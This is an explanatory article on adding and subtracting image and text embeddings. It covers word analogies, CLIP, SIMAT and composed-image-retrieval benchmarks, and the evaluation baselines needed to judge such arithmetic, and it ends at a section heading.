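# Adding and subtracting image and text embeddings, and what the results show about what a model has encoded

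## What does it mean to add and subtract embeddings?

An *embedding* is a vector, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, that a neural network assigns to a word, image or other input. Embedding arithmetic adds and subtracts these vectors, then searches for the known item whose embedding is nearest to the result. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes an embedding model as one that gives every input a vector of the same length and puts inputs with similar meanings close together. The paper's model, from Google, produces 768 numbers whether the input is one word or a video clip.

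"Close together" usually means a high *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies matching coordinates and adds the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, perpendicular vectors score 0 and opposite vectors score −1.

Embeddings are useful for search as long as similar items are close together. Adding and subtracting them tests the stricter condition that a step in the space has a stable meaning, so that the step from "blue" to "red" is roughly the same from any starting point.

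### The word analogies

The idea predates the models. Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed in 1973 that people hold concepts as points in a mental space and relations as steps between the points, as Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, recount. To answer "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", take the step from rat to pig and start it from goat. If a is to b as c is to d, the four points form a parallelogram:

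b − a ≈ d − c, and therefore d ≈ b − a + c

Forty years later, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found this in a neural network. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), they examined the word vectors of a language model they had trained only to predict the next word. In these vectors, apple − apples was close to car − cars, and king − man + woman was very close to queen. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed b − a + c and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. On 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", their best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, compared with a small fraction of a percent for guessing.

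The example became famous through word2vec, a faster method that Google released the same year. It learns word vectors by predicting a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) repeated the king and queen sum and chose between architectures partly by how well such sums worked. On their new test set of 19,544 questions, one version of word2vec answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of the questions about grammar correctly. An older recurrent network trained on the same data got 9% and 36%. The scoring counted synonyms of the right answer as mistakes, but it also made the questions easier by excluding the words in each question from the possible answers.

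How well the parallelogram holds depends a good deal on which analogies are tested. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on analogy tests but below 30% on a larger and more varied test.

### Putting images and text in one space

Subtracting the word "blue" from a photograph requires a *shared embedding space*, in which a model places both images and texts. The standard example of such a model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP is a *dual encoder*, in which one network turns an image into a vector and a separate network turns a text into a vector of the same length. The two networks process their inputs independently, and only their output vectors are compared.

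In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the texts that accompanied them. They used *contrastive training*. Each step computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text in a batch of N image-text pairs, which gives N × N numbers. It then adjusts the image and text networks to raise the similarities of the N true pairs and lower the rest. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step compared about a billion combinations.

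The usual loss for this goes by the name InfoNCE, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For matching images to texts it is

$$L_{\text{image→text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

Here x_i is the embedding of image i and y_i is the embedding of its matching text. Both are scaled to length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the matching text out of the N texts in the batch. A second loss uses the probability of the matching image given each text, and CLIP averages the two losses.

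The *temperature* τ controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the weight each caption gets. Suppose the right caption has a cosine of 0.3 with an image and a wrong caption has 0.2. At τ = 1, the right caption gets 1.1 times the weight of the wrong one. At 0.07, where CLIP's training began, it gets about 4 times the weight. At 0.01, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed, it gets about 22,000 times the weight.

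This loss contains only similarities between an image and a text. No term compares the step from a blue car to a red car with the step from a blue mug to a red mug. So if parallelograms appear in CLIP, they are a by-product of matching captions to pictures, and theories differ on why matching would produce them.

To search images with a trained model, someone embeds a *gallery* of images in advance, embeds a query, and sorts the gallery by cosine similarity to the query. *Recall at k* is the share of queries whose correct answer is among the first k results. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) report recall on MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*. With 5,000 test images in the gallery and no training on that collection, CLIP put the right image first for 37.8% of captions and in the top ten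 for 72.2%. Their dual encoder, ALIGN, reached 45.6% and 78.6%.

Newer systems use one network instead of two separate ones. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) send text, images, audio and video through a single network that outputs 3,072 numbers. They report that when searching MSCOCO images by caption, the correct image ranks first 62.9% of the time. They still train with a contrastive loss over cosine similarities divided by a temperature.

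### The query, worked through

Couairon, Douze and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Arithmetic of Multimodal Queries for Image Retrieval*, wrote the arithmetic for images and text in the form that later work has mostly kept:

x = image + λ(text2 − text1)

In their example, the image shows a cat sitting on grass, text1 is "cat", and text2 is "dog". Ideally, the gallery image nearest to x shows a dog sitting on grass. The part in brackets is the *difference vector*, which they call a delta vector. The *scaling factor* λ sets how far the query moves towards the new attribute, and the obvious choice is λ = 1. Their search excluded the input image from the results.

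This has the same parallelogram structure as the word example, but two corners are text embeddings and two are image embeddings. It requires a stronger assumption than the king and queen sum did, because the step from "blue" to "red" in text has to resemble the step from blue things to red things in images, even though different networks produce the two kinds of embedding.

A toy space makes the mechanics visible. The blue car is an old example, which *Unifying Visual-Semantic Embeddings with Multimodal Neural Language Models* (2014) introduced. Suppose that embeddings have only three coordinates, and that these stand for "car", "blue" and "red" in that order. An image of a blue car sits at (0.70, 0.70, 0.10), the text "blue" at (0, 1, 0) and the text "red" at (0, 0, 1). With λ = 1 the query is

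(0.70, 0.70, 0.10) − (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (0.70, −0.30, 1.10)

The gallery in this example contains a red car at (0.70, 0.10, 0.70), a red fire hydrant at (0.10, 0.10, 0.95) and the original blue car. The query has a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with the red car, 0.84 with the hydrant and 0.29 with the blue car, so the search returns the red car.

The match is imperfect for a simple reason. The image had only 0.70 of "blue" in it and the query took away a full 1, which left a negative amount of blue and rather too much red. Other scaling factors give different results:

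| λ | Red car | Red hydrant | Original blue car | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.94 | original |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.74 | red car |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.29 | red car |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | −0.08 | red hydrant |

When λ is small, adding redness barely moves the query away from the starting image, so the search returns that same image unless a rule excludes it. When λ is too large, redness outweighs the car in the query. A value in between gives the intended result, but the formula doesn't determine that value in advance.

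The example names its axes for convenience. In a real model the coordinates have no labels, and training gives no reason to expect any single one to mean "red". The loss depends only on the angles between vectors, so rotating the whole space, images and texts together, would leave it unchanged. Such a rotation would spread "red" over many coordinates, but the arithmetic would still come out the same, because adding and subtracting vectors does not depend on how the axes lie. It depends on red having a consistent direction, whether or not that direction lines up with an axis.

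### Three claims that a successful query might support

If the search returns the red car, one might conclude that the embedding contains the colour, that it contains the colour as a separate piece that can be swapped out, or that the model uses that piece in its computation. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

**The information is present** if some method can recover the colour from the embedding. The usual test is a *linear probe*, a classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict the attribute from a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, while the model stays fixed. If the probe does well on new images, the information is there. Retrieval is also fairly direct evidence, because if the image embeddings contained no information about colour, a query for a red car could favour red cars over blue ones only by luck or through something correlated with colour in the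 gallery.

**The information is arranged additively.** This is the claim that an embedding is roughly a sum of vectors, one for "red", one for "car" and so on, so that changing blue to red is the same step for every object. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the general form as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the network's internal vector and each c represents one concept. The usual measure of fit is *R²*, the share of the variance among the embeddings that the sum explains. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and an R² of 0 is no better than using the average embedding for everything.

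Information can be present without this arrangement. For example, four images could each have their own coordinate: blue car (1, 0, 0, 0), red car (0, 1, 0, 0), blue mug (0, 0, 1, 0), red mug (0, 0, 0, 1). A linear probe with weights (−1, 1, −1, 1) separates red from blue without error. Yet the step from blue car to red car is perpendicular to the step from blue mug to red mug, and adding the car's step to the blue mug gives a vector whose cosine with the red mug is exactly 0. The best additive approximation still has an R² of two thirds, because there are so few images to fit. A middling R² is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the R² for vectors with no shared structure.

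Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show a similar gap in a simulation where they knew the underlying factors exactly. They passed two hidden numbers through a fixed random transformation and then a small network, and measured how well a linear readout of the network's output could recover them. Even with random, untrained weights, the readout was nearly perfect once the network was about 100 units wide. They also measured the reverse R², which is the share of the variance in the output that the two numbers could linearly explain. It levelled off near 0.2 for wide random networks, but was 0.99 for a trained network 1,024 units wide with a penalty on large weights.

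These networks differed in their reverse R² but not in their probe results. But a low reverse R² may mean that the factor lies along a curve, or only that the embedding also contains many other things. For example, colour could follow the parallelogram perfectly and still account for only a small part of the differences between photographs.

Retrieval by itself doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the researcher adds and subtracts the embeddings outside the network, after the encoders have finished. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the inner workings of networks, points out that a representation can hold something that no later step uses, perhaps a leftover from earlier processing. To show that the model uses the supposed red direction, a researcher has to change it inside a working system and see whether the output changes as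 predicted.

Work on language models makes much the same distinctions. Lee and colleagues describe an influential formulation by Park and co-authors with three parts: word pairs that differ in one concept share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Park and co-authors proved that the three fit together when angles are measured in a suitable way, but their proof covers only a model's last layer.

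In practice, a direction that can be used to read a concept from a model's vectors can have little effect on the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a word's parent category could be read from a model's internal vectors, and whether moving the vectors along the same directions changed the words the model predicted. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both tests. With Qwen3 14B, the readout was often reasonable, but moving the vectors along those directions had only a weak effect on the predictions.

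## How often does the arithmetic find the right image?

The blue car query came with a short derivation. Kiros, Salakhutdinov and Zemel, in *Unifying Visual-Semantic Embeddings with Multimodal Neural Language Models*, trained one version of their model with a text encoder that only adds up word vectors. In that version, the embedding of "blue car" is the vector for "blue" plus the vector for "car". Training moves the embedding of each caption towards the embedding of its image, so afterwards

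image of a blue car ≈ blue + car

image of a red car ≈ red + car

Subtracting "blue" from both sides of the first line gives car ≈ image of a blue car − blue. Substituting that for "car" in the second line gives

image of a red car ≈ image of a blue car − blue + red

The error in this last line is the difference between the errors in the two lines it came from. Any error that the lines for blue cars and red cars share cancels out, so the last line can be more accurate than the two before it.

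The derivation requires a text encoder that sums word vectors. The paper's main model instead used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and can take word order into account. With the LSTM, the regularities were "not well observed", which the researchers attributed to a sentence no longer being just a sum of its words. Yet the LSTM was much better at ordinary search. On Flickr8K, with 1,000 test images, it ranked the right image first for 10.4% of captions. DeViSE, an older model that averages word vectors, did so for 5.9%. The researchers considered DeViSE roughly equivalent to their additive encoder.

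Their evidence for the arithmetic was a set of example pictures, and they gave no success rate. They took query images from the web and, for each sum, displayed the four nearest images from SBU, a collection of a million captioned photographs on which they had also trained the model. The results of the sums depended heavily on the query image, whereas a search for the word "night" alone returned arbitrary night scenes.

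Kiros and colleagues expected sensible results only if the model recognises what the image shows, the subtracted word is relevant to the image, and the gallery contains an image that fits the query. These conditions are reasonable, but researchers could also use them to explain away any failure. For a fair test, they have to choose queries that meet the conditions before seeing any results, and then count every result.

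Later demonstrations didn't measure how often the arithmetic finds the right image either. ALIGN's developers searched 160 million images by adding text embeddings to image embeddings, for example to find a beige version of a pair of black shoes, and preferred to give the text twice the weight of the image. ImageBind, which Meta released in 2023, also puts sounds in the shared space, and its developers added the embedding of a sound to that of a picture. Other researchers have done similar arithmetic with embeddings of recipes and food. In each case, people chose the examples by hand.

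### SIMAT

Couairon and colleagues built SIMAT, a test with enough queries to give a success rate. Its gallery contains 5,989 crops from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed labels. Each crop is labeled with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "man, sitting on, chair", and the subject is always a person or an animal. A query changes one of the three, for example "man" to "woman". The researchers allowed a change only if some image in the gallery had the resulting label. This gave them 17,996 queries over 645 distinct labels.

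Couairon and colleagues checked the answers with OSCAR, a separate model that estimates the probability that a caption describes an image. An answer counts as correct if OSCAR gives the target caption a probability above 0.5. They didn't require an exact label match because several labels can fit the same photograph, so requiring one would reject many good answers. The final score gives less weight to the most common changes so that they don't dominate it.

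They also used OSCAR to screen the queries. The starting image had to score above 0.9 for its own caption and below 0.1 for the target caption, so it is never a correct answer. They excluded it from the results, which makes the test easier by removing a wrong answer close to the query.

OSCAR checks only whether the retrieved image matches the target caption. If the query is meant to turn a cat on grass into a dog on grass, any image of a dog on grass counts as correct. So SIMAT measures whether the search changed one part of the label and kept the other two, but not whether the lighting, background or pose stayed the same. Keeping such details is the main reason to start from an image instead of a sentence.

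These are the results for CLIP without any further training:

| Query | First result correct | At least one of the first five correct |
|---|---|---|
| Image + difference vector, λ = 1 | 15.9% | 39.2% |
| Image + difference vector, λ = 3 | 35.4% | 67.6% |
| Nearest caption + difference vector | 39.7% | 71.0% |
| Target caption alone | 65.9% | 95.6% |

With a scaling factor of 1, the arithmetic finds the right image about one time in six. Tripling the difference vector more than doubles the success rate, as we would expect if the vector from "cat" to "dog" in CLIP's text embeddings is shorter than the vector from cat images to dog images, or points partly in the wrong direction.

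The last row is the fairest baseline for the others. There, CLIP searches with the full description of the wanted image, such as "A man sitting on a chair", and no arithmetic is involved. The first result is right only 65.9% of the time, so some of the arithmetic's failures are ordinary search failures or mistakes by OSCAR. At λ = 3, the arithmetic succeeds a little over half as often as this search.

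The third row replaces the starting image with the nearest of SIMAT's own captions and adds the difference vector to that caption's embedding. This works better than adding the same vector to the image embedding, even though a caption leaves out most of what a photograph contains. The comparison favours the caption somewhat, because the candidate captions always include the right one and OSCAR ignores everything the caption omits. Still, the better result with captions shows that part of the difficulty is in applying a difference between text embeddings to an image embedding.

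### Why better search did not bring better arithmetic

Couairon and colleagues then tried to improve the embedding space with very little training. They froze CLIP's two encoders and trained one linear layer on top of each, using COCO's captioned photographs and the usual contrastive loss. A linear layer can rotate, stretch or discard directions in an embedding, but it can't extract anything new from the image.

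The result depended strongly on the temperature τ, which stayed fixed during each training run. The best combination, τ = 0.1 and λ = 1, succeeded on 48.2% of queries. Searching with the target caption in the same retrained space succeeded on 75.4%, so the arithmetic now succeeded nearly two thirds as often. It also no longer needed an inflated scaling factor, as λ = 1 is the value theory predicts for a space where the steps match.

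But ordinary search on COCO, which matches captions to photographs, worked best at τ = 0.01, which was not the best setting for arithmetic.

The same pattern appeared when they swapped the encoders. They tried ResNet-50, a much older image network, and FastText, which represents a sentence as a weighted sum of word vectors. They trained all the combinations below at τ = 0.1 and tested them with λ = 1:

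| Image encoder | Text encoder | Right image first, COCO search | SIMAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | FastText | 15.2% | 44.6% |
| CLIP | FastText | 21.9% | 47.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 22.3% | 44.5% |
| CLIP | CLIP | 34.8% | 48.2% |

From the top row to the bottom row, search performance more than doubles, while the arithmetic improves by less than four points.

One explanation is that caption search works if the right image scores even slightly higher than the others, while arithmetic works only if the same change in content shifts the embedding in a consistent way, even between images that a caption search would never confuse.

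The temperature affects how much of this the loss controls. At τ = 0.01, even a modest lead for the right caption brings the loss close to zero, and only a few near misses still affect training. At τ = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 in cosine similarity gives the right caption only 2.7 times the weight of a wrong one, so training continues to adjust the similarities of many mismatched pairs. This could plausibly make the space more regular. Couairon and colleagues measured the effect of temperature but did not test this explanation.

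Some changes that improve search may make the arithmetic less accurate. The derivation assumes that the text encoder just adds up word vectors. An encoder must do more than that to distinguish "a man on a horse" from "a horse on a man", and the LSTM is an early example of one that does.

A more regular text space did not solve the problem either. Couairon and colleagues also applied difference vectors to captions and checked whether the result matched the right new caption. It did 94.4% of the time with FastText and 82.4% with CLIP's text encoder, yet the two encoders' scores on images were within a point of each other.

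The choice of words for the difference vector mattered for some encoders. LASER, which was designed for whole sentences, scored 37.7% with single words. When Couairon and colleagues instead averaged the differences between full captions, such as "A man sitting on a chair" and "A woman sitting on a chair", its score rose to 43.8%. The same change took CLIP's best score to 53.5%, at λ = 1.5. However, the averages used SIMAT's own captions, so the scores help explain the gap between encoders but are not a fair test result.

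When the search fails, it often seems to get close. One query was for a man leaning on a rail, and the result showed a bench. In another common kind of failure, the new object was right but the relation had changed.

### Removing, replacing and adding

SIMAT only tests replacing one thing with another. *MA-CIR* (Byun, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tests replacing separately from adding and removing. It is a test of *composed image retrieval*, the task of finding an image from a reference image and a written instruction, such as a photograph of a red dress and "change to black". The blue car query has the same goal, but in composed image retrieval a system can combine the image and the text in any way.

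Generative models created the images, and people checked them. The gallery contains hard negatives, which differ from the right image only in a small region. The score is the share of queries for which the right image comes first, so a system gets no credit for finding one that is roughly similar.

The simplest entries in the comparison use CLIP with the instruction alone, the image alone, or both. In this field, the label "Image+Text" usually means adding or averaging the two embeddings. Slerp instead takes a point on the arc between them. CIReVL describes the reference image in words, has a language model rewrite the description, and searches with the result. E5-V takes its embeddings from a multimodal language model, which reads images as well as text. The last entry is Byun and colleagues' own version of E5-V, which they trained further on sets of texts that include hard negatives.

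The table averages the scores in *MA-CIR* over categories such as colour, size, action and position, with equal weight for each category:

| Query | Removing | Replacing | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 2.6% | 18.1% | 13.5% |
| Image only | 10.5% | 2.9% | 15.6% |
| Image+Text | 9.5% | 5.1% | 25.9% |
| Slerp | 8.7% | 26.1% | 27.9% |
| CIReVL | 25.8% | 36.2% | 26.5% |
| E5-V | 21.6% | 25.7% | 56.2% |
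| E5-V, trained further | 52.8% | 38.7% | 54.1% |

Image+Text helps when the task is to add something. For removing, it does slightly worse than using the image alone, and for replacing, it does much worse than using the text alone. This makes sense because an instruction to remove a dog still contains the word "dog", and a plain sum doesn't subtract it. Replacement has a similar problem because the old attribute remains in the image embedding and the sum only adds the new one.

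Colour is an exception, which matters for the blue car example. Image+Text found the right image for 24.8% of colour replacements, compared with 7.3% for the instruction alone and 17.4% for the image alone. In each of the other seven categories, it found the right image for no more than 4% of replacements.

These entries all omit the blue car formula's subtraction of a vector for the unwanted attribute, so their scores don't show how much that step would help. A larger CLIP model barely improved the vector methods, as SIMAT also found. Slerp averaged 21.2% with the smallest of five image encoders and 21.6% with the largest.

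The artificial images probably don't explain the low scores. Byun and colleagues also photographed real objects in similar arrangements for about 100 queries, and the results differed from the main ones by less than 3% on average.

### Training a model to respect differences

If contrastive training doesn't ask for consistent steps, one remedy is to change the training. Sam, Willmott and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences*, had a language model, Llama 2, read pairs of COCO captions and describe how the two images would differ. From 1,000 images they obtained roughly 560,000 descriptions. They then trained CLIP so that

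g(image 1) − g(image 2) ≈ f(description of the difference)

where g is the image encoder and f is the text encoder. In other words, the step between two images should point the same way as the text that describes that step. They call the result PC-CLIP.

The main test shows the model two images and a statement such as "The first image is larger". The model gets the answer right if the difference between the two image embeddings has a positive dot product with the embedding of the true statement. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

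| Task | CLIP | PC-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, various attributes | 51.7% | 58.5% |
| Larger or smaller animals | 54.9% | 67.4% |
| Birds, described differences | 53.3% | 67.6% |
| Yellow or blue flowers | 53.0% | 64.9% |

Training on the same COCO images with ordinary captions left CLIP near 50%, so the gain came from the comparisons, not from extra training.

Sam and colleagues updated only the text encoder, so the image embeddings and the differences between them stayed the same. Those differences must already have contained some usable information about size and colour. Before the update, CLIP lacked a text embedding for "the first image is larger" that pointed in the same direction as those differences.

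Sam and colleagues' PC-CLIP test and Couairon and colleagues' SIMAT test use different text vectors. This helps explain why Sam and colleagues write that CLIP lacks the king and queen property, while Couairon and colleagues got a third of their queries right. SIMAT subtracts the embedding of one word from that of another, and both words appear in millions of CLIP's training captions. The PC-CLIP test uses the embedding of a whole sentence that describes a comparison. Captions describe single images, so training did little to teach CLIP how to embed such a sentence.

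PC-CLIP's arithmetic is still far from exact. For pairs of classes that the model often confused, Sam and colleagues compared the difference between the two class embeddings with the embedding of a sentence describing that difference. Across five datasets, the average cosine similarity ranged from −0.19 to 0.08 in CLIP and from −0.07 to 0.27 in PC-CLIP, so most of the vectors compared are close to perpendicular even after training.

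They also fed the sum of two text embeddings, one for an object and one for a colour, into an image generator. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the pictures matched on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.75 to 2.33. Ordinary search on Flickr30k also improved, with PC-CLIP ranking the right image first for 69.8% of captions, up from 64.9%. So better arithmetic doesn't have to make search worse, although none of these tests involved searching a gallery with an edited image embedding.

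Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025), in *No Trust Issues Here*, trained directly for that kind of search. They entered a contest with queries such as "Remove motor and add Microwave". Its rules banned large language models and object detectors at search time. A small text model picked out the objects to add and remove, and the system computed

query = image + sum of added objects − sum of removed objects

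Plain arithmetic with a scaling factor of 1 ranked the right image first for 95.38% of queries. The second-best result was 88.59%.

The figure is far above anything on SIMAT, but Nafisi and colleagues had first trained the last layer of the image encoder on example queries to bring the sum close to the target image. The queries also involved only whole objects. The result shows that a small amount of training can make the arithmetic work very well for one kind of change, but we can infer little from it about what ordinary contrastive training produces.

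### What current systems do instead

Many newer embedding models are built on multimodal language models. They process the reference image and the instruction together and output one vector for the pair, so the user doesn't add or subtract embeddings.

Few tests compare plain embedding arithmetic with vision-language models that can reason about the question. *Multi-modal Reasoning with LLMs for Visual Semantic Arithmetic* (2026) includes a subtraction task, in which the difference between two items should identify the relation between them, and a three-term task in the style of king − man + woman. Methods that added and subtracted embeddings did much worse than the reasoning models. The comparison is partly one of effort, since a reasoning model can work through several steps and the arithmetic has only one.

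The arithmetic itself has also improved a little. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports results for six models on FashionIQ, a collection of clothing photographs with requested changes. All six had better recall when the text vector kept only features that images and texts share.

Other systems caption the reference image, ask a language model to rewrite the caption according to the instruction, and use CLIP to search for images that match the new caption. This resembles the "nearest caption" method in SIMAT, except that a language model replaces the difference vector. According to *Less is More* (2026), a long caption may mention irrelevant details or objects that aren't in the image, and these pull the query in the wrong direction.

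*Towards Vision-Free CIR* (Shimada, Ng and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach further by removing image embeddings altogether. GPT-4.1 captions the reference image and every image in the gallery, then rewrites the reference caption. A text embedding model compares the captions, and the system also checks a short list of attributes, such as the number of subjects. Finally, GPT-4.1 reads the 50 best candidates and scores each from 0 to 10.

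On CIRR, a standard test with photographs of everyday scenes, this system ranked the right image first for 44.04% of queries, compared with 35.25% for LinCIR, the best CLIP-based system in the comparison. But without the final scoring by GPT-4.1, the text-only system ranked the right image first for only 14.83%, and Shimada and colleagues did not give the CLIP-based systems an equivalent final step. Most of the gain therefore came from a language model scoring the candidates. The text-only system and LinCIR were nearly level at placing the right image in the first ten results, at 77.66% and 76.05%.

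On FashionIQ, LinCIR ranked the right image in the top ten for 45.11% of queries, compared with 34.59% for the other method. Captions lose fine details of cut and texture that image embeddings keep.

The scores of 44% on CIRR and 35% on SIMAT don't show that the newer method is better, because the galleries, the instructions and the rules for a correct answer all differ. CIRR is also a poor test of combining an image with a text. Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, gave eleven recent embedding models each query in full, then only the instruction, then only the image. For 83.6% of CIRR's queries, at least one model found the right image in its first ten results using only the instruction or only the image. For example, a model hardly needs the reference image to follow an instruction like "Show three bottles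 of soft drink".

That percentage is based on a lenient standard, since a query counts as solvable if any of eleven models solves it from either half. The model with the most such successes accounted for 64.4%. Even so, the best score with only the instruction was 56.7%, compared with 70.1% with the full query.

Attimonelli and colleagues then removed the queries that could be solved from the image or the text alone and had people check the rest. On CIRR, 303 of 4,170 queries remained. Most of the rejected ones were too vague and fitted many images besides the official answer. Qwen3-VL-8B found the right image in its first ten results for 70.1% of queries before the filtering and 24.1% after. Some drop was inevitable, since the filter removed many of the queries that models could solve. Even so, current systems have much room to improve on queries that depend on both the image and the text.

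Other new tests address the same weaknesses. Mahadev, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PinPoint*, give each of their 7,635 queries an average of about nine correct answers, so that a system doesn't lose credit for finding a good image other than a single official answer. *Rethinking Composed Image Retrieval Evaluation* (2026) sorts its queries by type of edit and finds that training on suitable examples fixes the errors on some types, while errors on others seem to reflect limits in how current models work.

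This work still uses the difference vector, but it can serve a different purpose. *Preserve-and-Compose Training for Composed Image Retrieval* (2026) introduces Chord scoring, which ranks each candidate image partly by its similarity to the query and partly by whether the change from the reference image to the candidate matches the requested change. Chord scoring therefore uses difference vectors to check existing images, whereas the blue car formula uses one to predict where the answer should be.

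## When is a correct retrieval weak evidence about the model?

A search returns the red car if the red car's embedding is closer to the query than any other embedding in the gallery. This can happen even if the step from "blue" to "red" varies widely from object to object. The red car may be the picture most like the source image, or the only red thing in the gallery.

Researchers worked through this problem for word analogies between 2016 and 2020, and most of what they found applies to images too.

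### Barring the words in the question

*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) tested word2vec vectors on the questions Google released with the method. For "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?", the usual scoring excludes all three words as answers. Without that rule, the nearest word was the starting word (here "scream") in 93% of cases and the second word ("debugging") in another 5%.

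*The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018) reports a similar result with GloVe. Vectors of 300 numbers scored 71.85% on the same questions under the usual rule and 19.42% without it. Vectors of 50 numbers fell less, from 46.24% to 30.43%, so the longer vectors beat the shorter ones only under the usual rule. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) reports that GloVe's accuracy on a harder set of 98,000 questions fell from 26.1% to 6.0% without the rule.

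Schluter's explanation is that the two words in a pair are often so close together that the difference between their vectors is almost zero. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found instead that these differences are about as long as the word vectors themselves, and that the problem is their direction.

To see why direction matters, let c be the starting word, d the right answer and t the step taken from the other pair, and let all word vectors have length 1. The query c + t is closer to d than to c if

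(c + t) · (d − c) > 0, or equivalently t · (d − c) > 1 − c · d

If t is as long as the true step d − c, then c + t is closer to d than to c only when the cosine between the two steps is above 0.5 (an angle of less than 60°). Fournier and colleagues found much lower average cosines in word2vec, from 0.03 for relations such as synonyms to 0.30 for grammatical endings, so the query usually stays closest to the word it started from.

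Multiplying the step by a scaling factor λ lowers the threshold to 1/(2λ), which is about 0.17 at λ = 3. A large λ can therefore make up for a step that points in a poor direction. It also gives the text more weight in the query, so it becomes more important to check whether searching with the text alone would retrieve the same answer.

Linzen accepts that a person would never answer "scream" either, but notes that excluding the input words from the possible answers can raise the score without providing any evidence about how the vectors are arranged. The same is true for images. Someone who asks for a red version of a blue car doesn't want the original image back, so a search engine should exclude it, but a researcher studying the embeddings should also report the results without this exclusion.

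How much it helps to exclude the source image from the results depends on the rest of the gallery. Couairon and colleagues say that excluding it helped in SIMAT because their gallery is small and its embeddings are sparse. But each SIMAT label has at least two images and about nine on average, so another image with the source's label can usually still outrank the right answer. In a gallery with one picture of each thing, excluding the source would remove the only image likely to do so.

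### Searching with part of the query

Linzen also tried to answer the questions while ignoring some of the words. For plurals, such as "banana is to bananas as dog is to what?", taking the nearest neighbour of the third word (here "dog") was right 70% of the time. Rogers and colleagues point out that the full arithmetic added only about ten percentage points to this. Subtracting the step from "banana" to "bananas", instead of adding it, was still right for 45% of plurals. A noun's plural is often its nearest neighbour, so almost any small move from the noun will lead to it.

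Averaged over 14 kinds of question, the full arithmetic scored 60%. Returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word scored about 24%, and adding the second word without subtracting the first scored about 31%. The full arithmetic therefore helped, but simpler methods achieved a good part of its score.

These baselines can change which vectors look best. Linzen compared three sets of word2vec vectors trained with different amounts of surrounding text. The set that used two words on each side had the lowest score, 53%, but gave the strongest evidence for consistent steps because it beat the nearest-neighbour baseline by 42 points. The set that scored 60% beat that baseline by 36 points.

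Linzen also tested the questions in reverse. If a step is consistent, it should work equally well in both directions. Going from a US city to its state succeeded 69% of the time, but going from a state to a city succeeded 17% of the time. A state has many cities, so there is no single step from a state back to a city.

Rogers and colleagues sorted their questions by the cosine similarity between the starting word and the right answer. GloVe's accuracy was 1.3% when this similarity was below 0.1 and 85.5% when it was between 0.8 and 0.9. This is a concern for image arithmetic because the source and the target are usually similar by design, as with a blue car and a red car that differ almost only in colour.

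Image retrieval also has the opposite problem, in which the text alone is enough to find the right image. The tests of full and partial queries by Attimonelli and colleagues involve no vector arithmetic, but they show how common both problems are. For 53.8% of queries in CIRR, at least one model found the right image in its first ten results from the instruction alone, and none did from the image alone. The reverse was true for 8.9%, and either half alone was enough for another 20.9%. Only 6.5% needed both halves, and no model solved the rest.

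A bigger gallery doesn't necessarily fix this. Another test, CIRCO, has a gallery of 123,403 images, nearly six times as many as CIRR, yet one half of the query was still enough for 74.5% of its queries. CIRCO accepts several correct images per query, which makes shortcuts easier, but the content of the extra images also matters. If the correct image shows a red car, adding photographs that look nothing like it won't make it harder to find.

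Couairon and colleagues' comparison for CLIP without further training doesn't include searches using only the source image or only the new word. It therefore doesn't show how much of the 35.4% success rate at λ = 3 depended on the arithmetic.

### A wrong step that finds the red car

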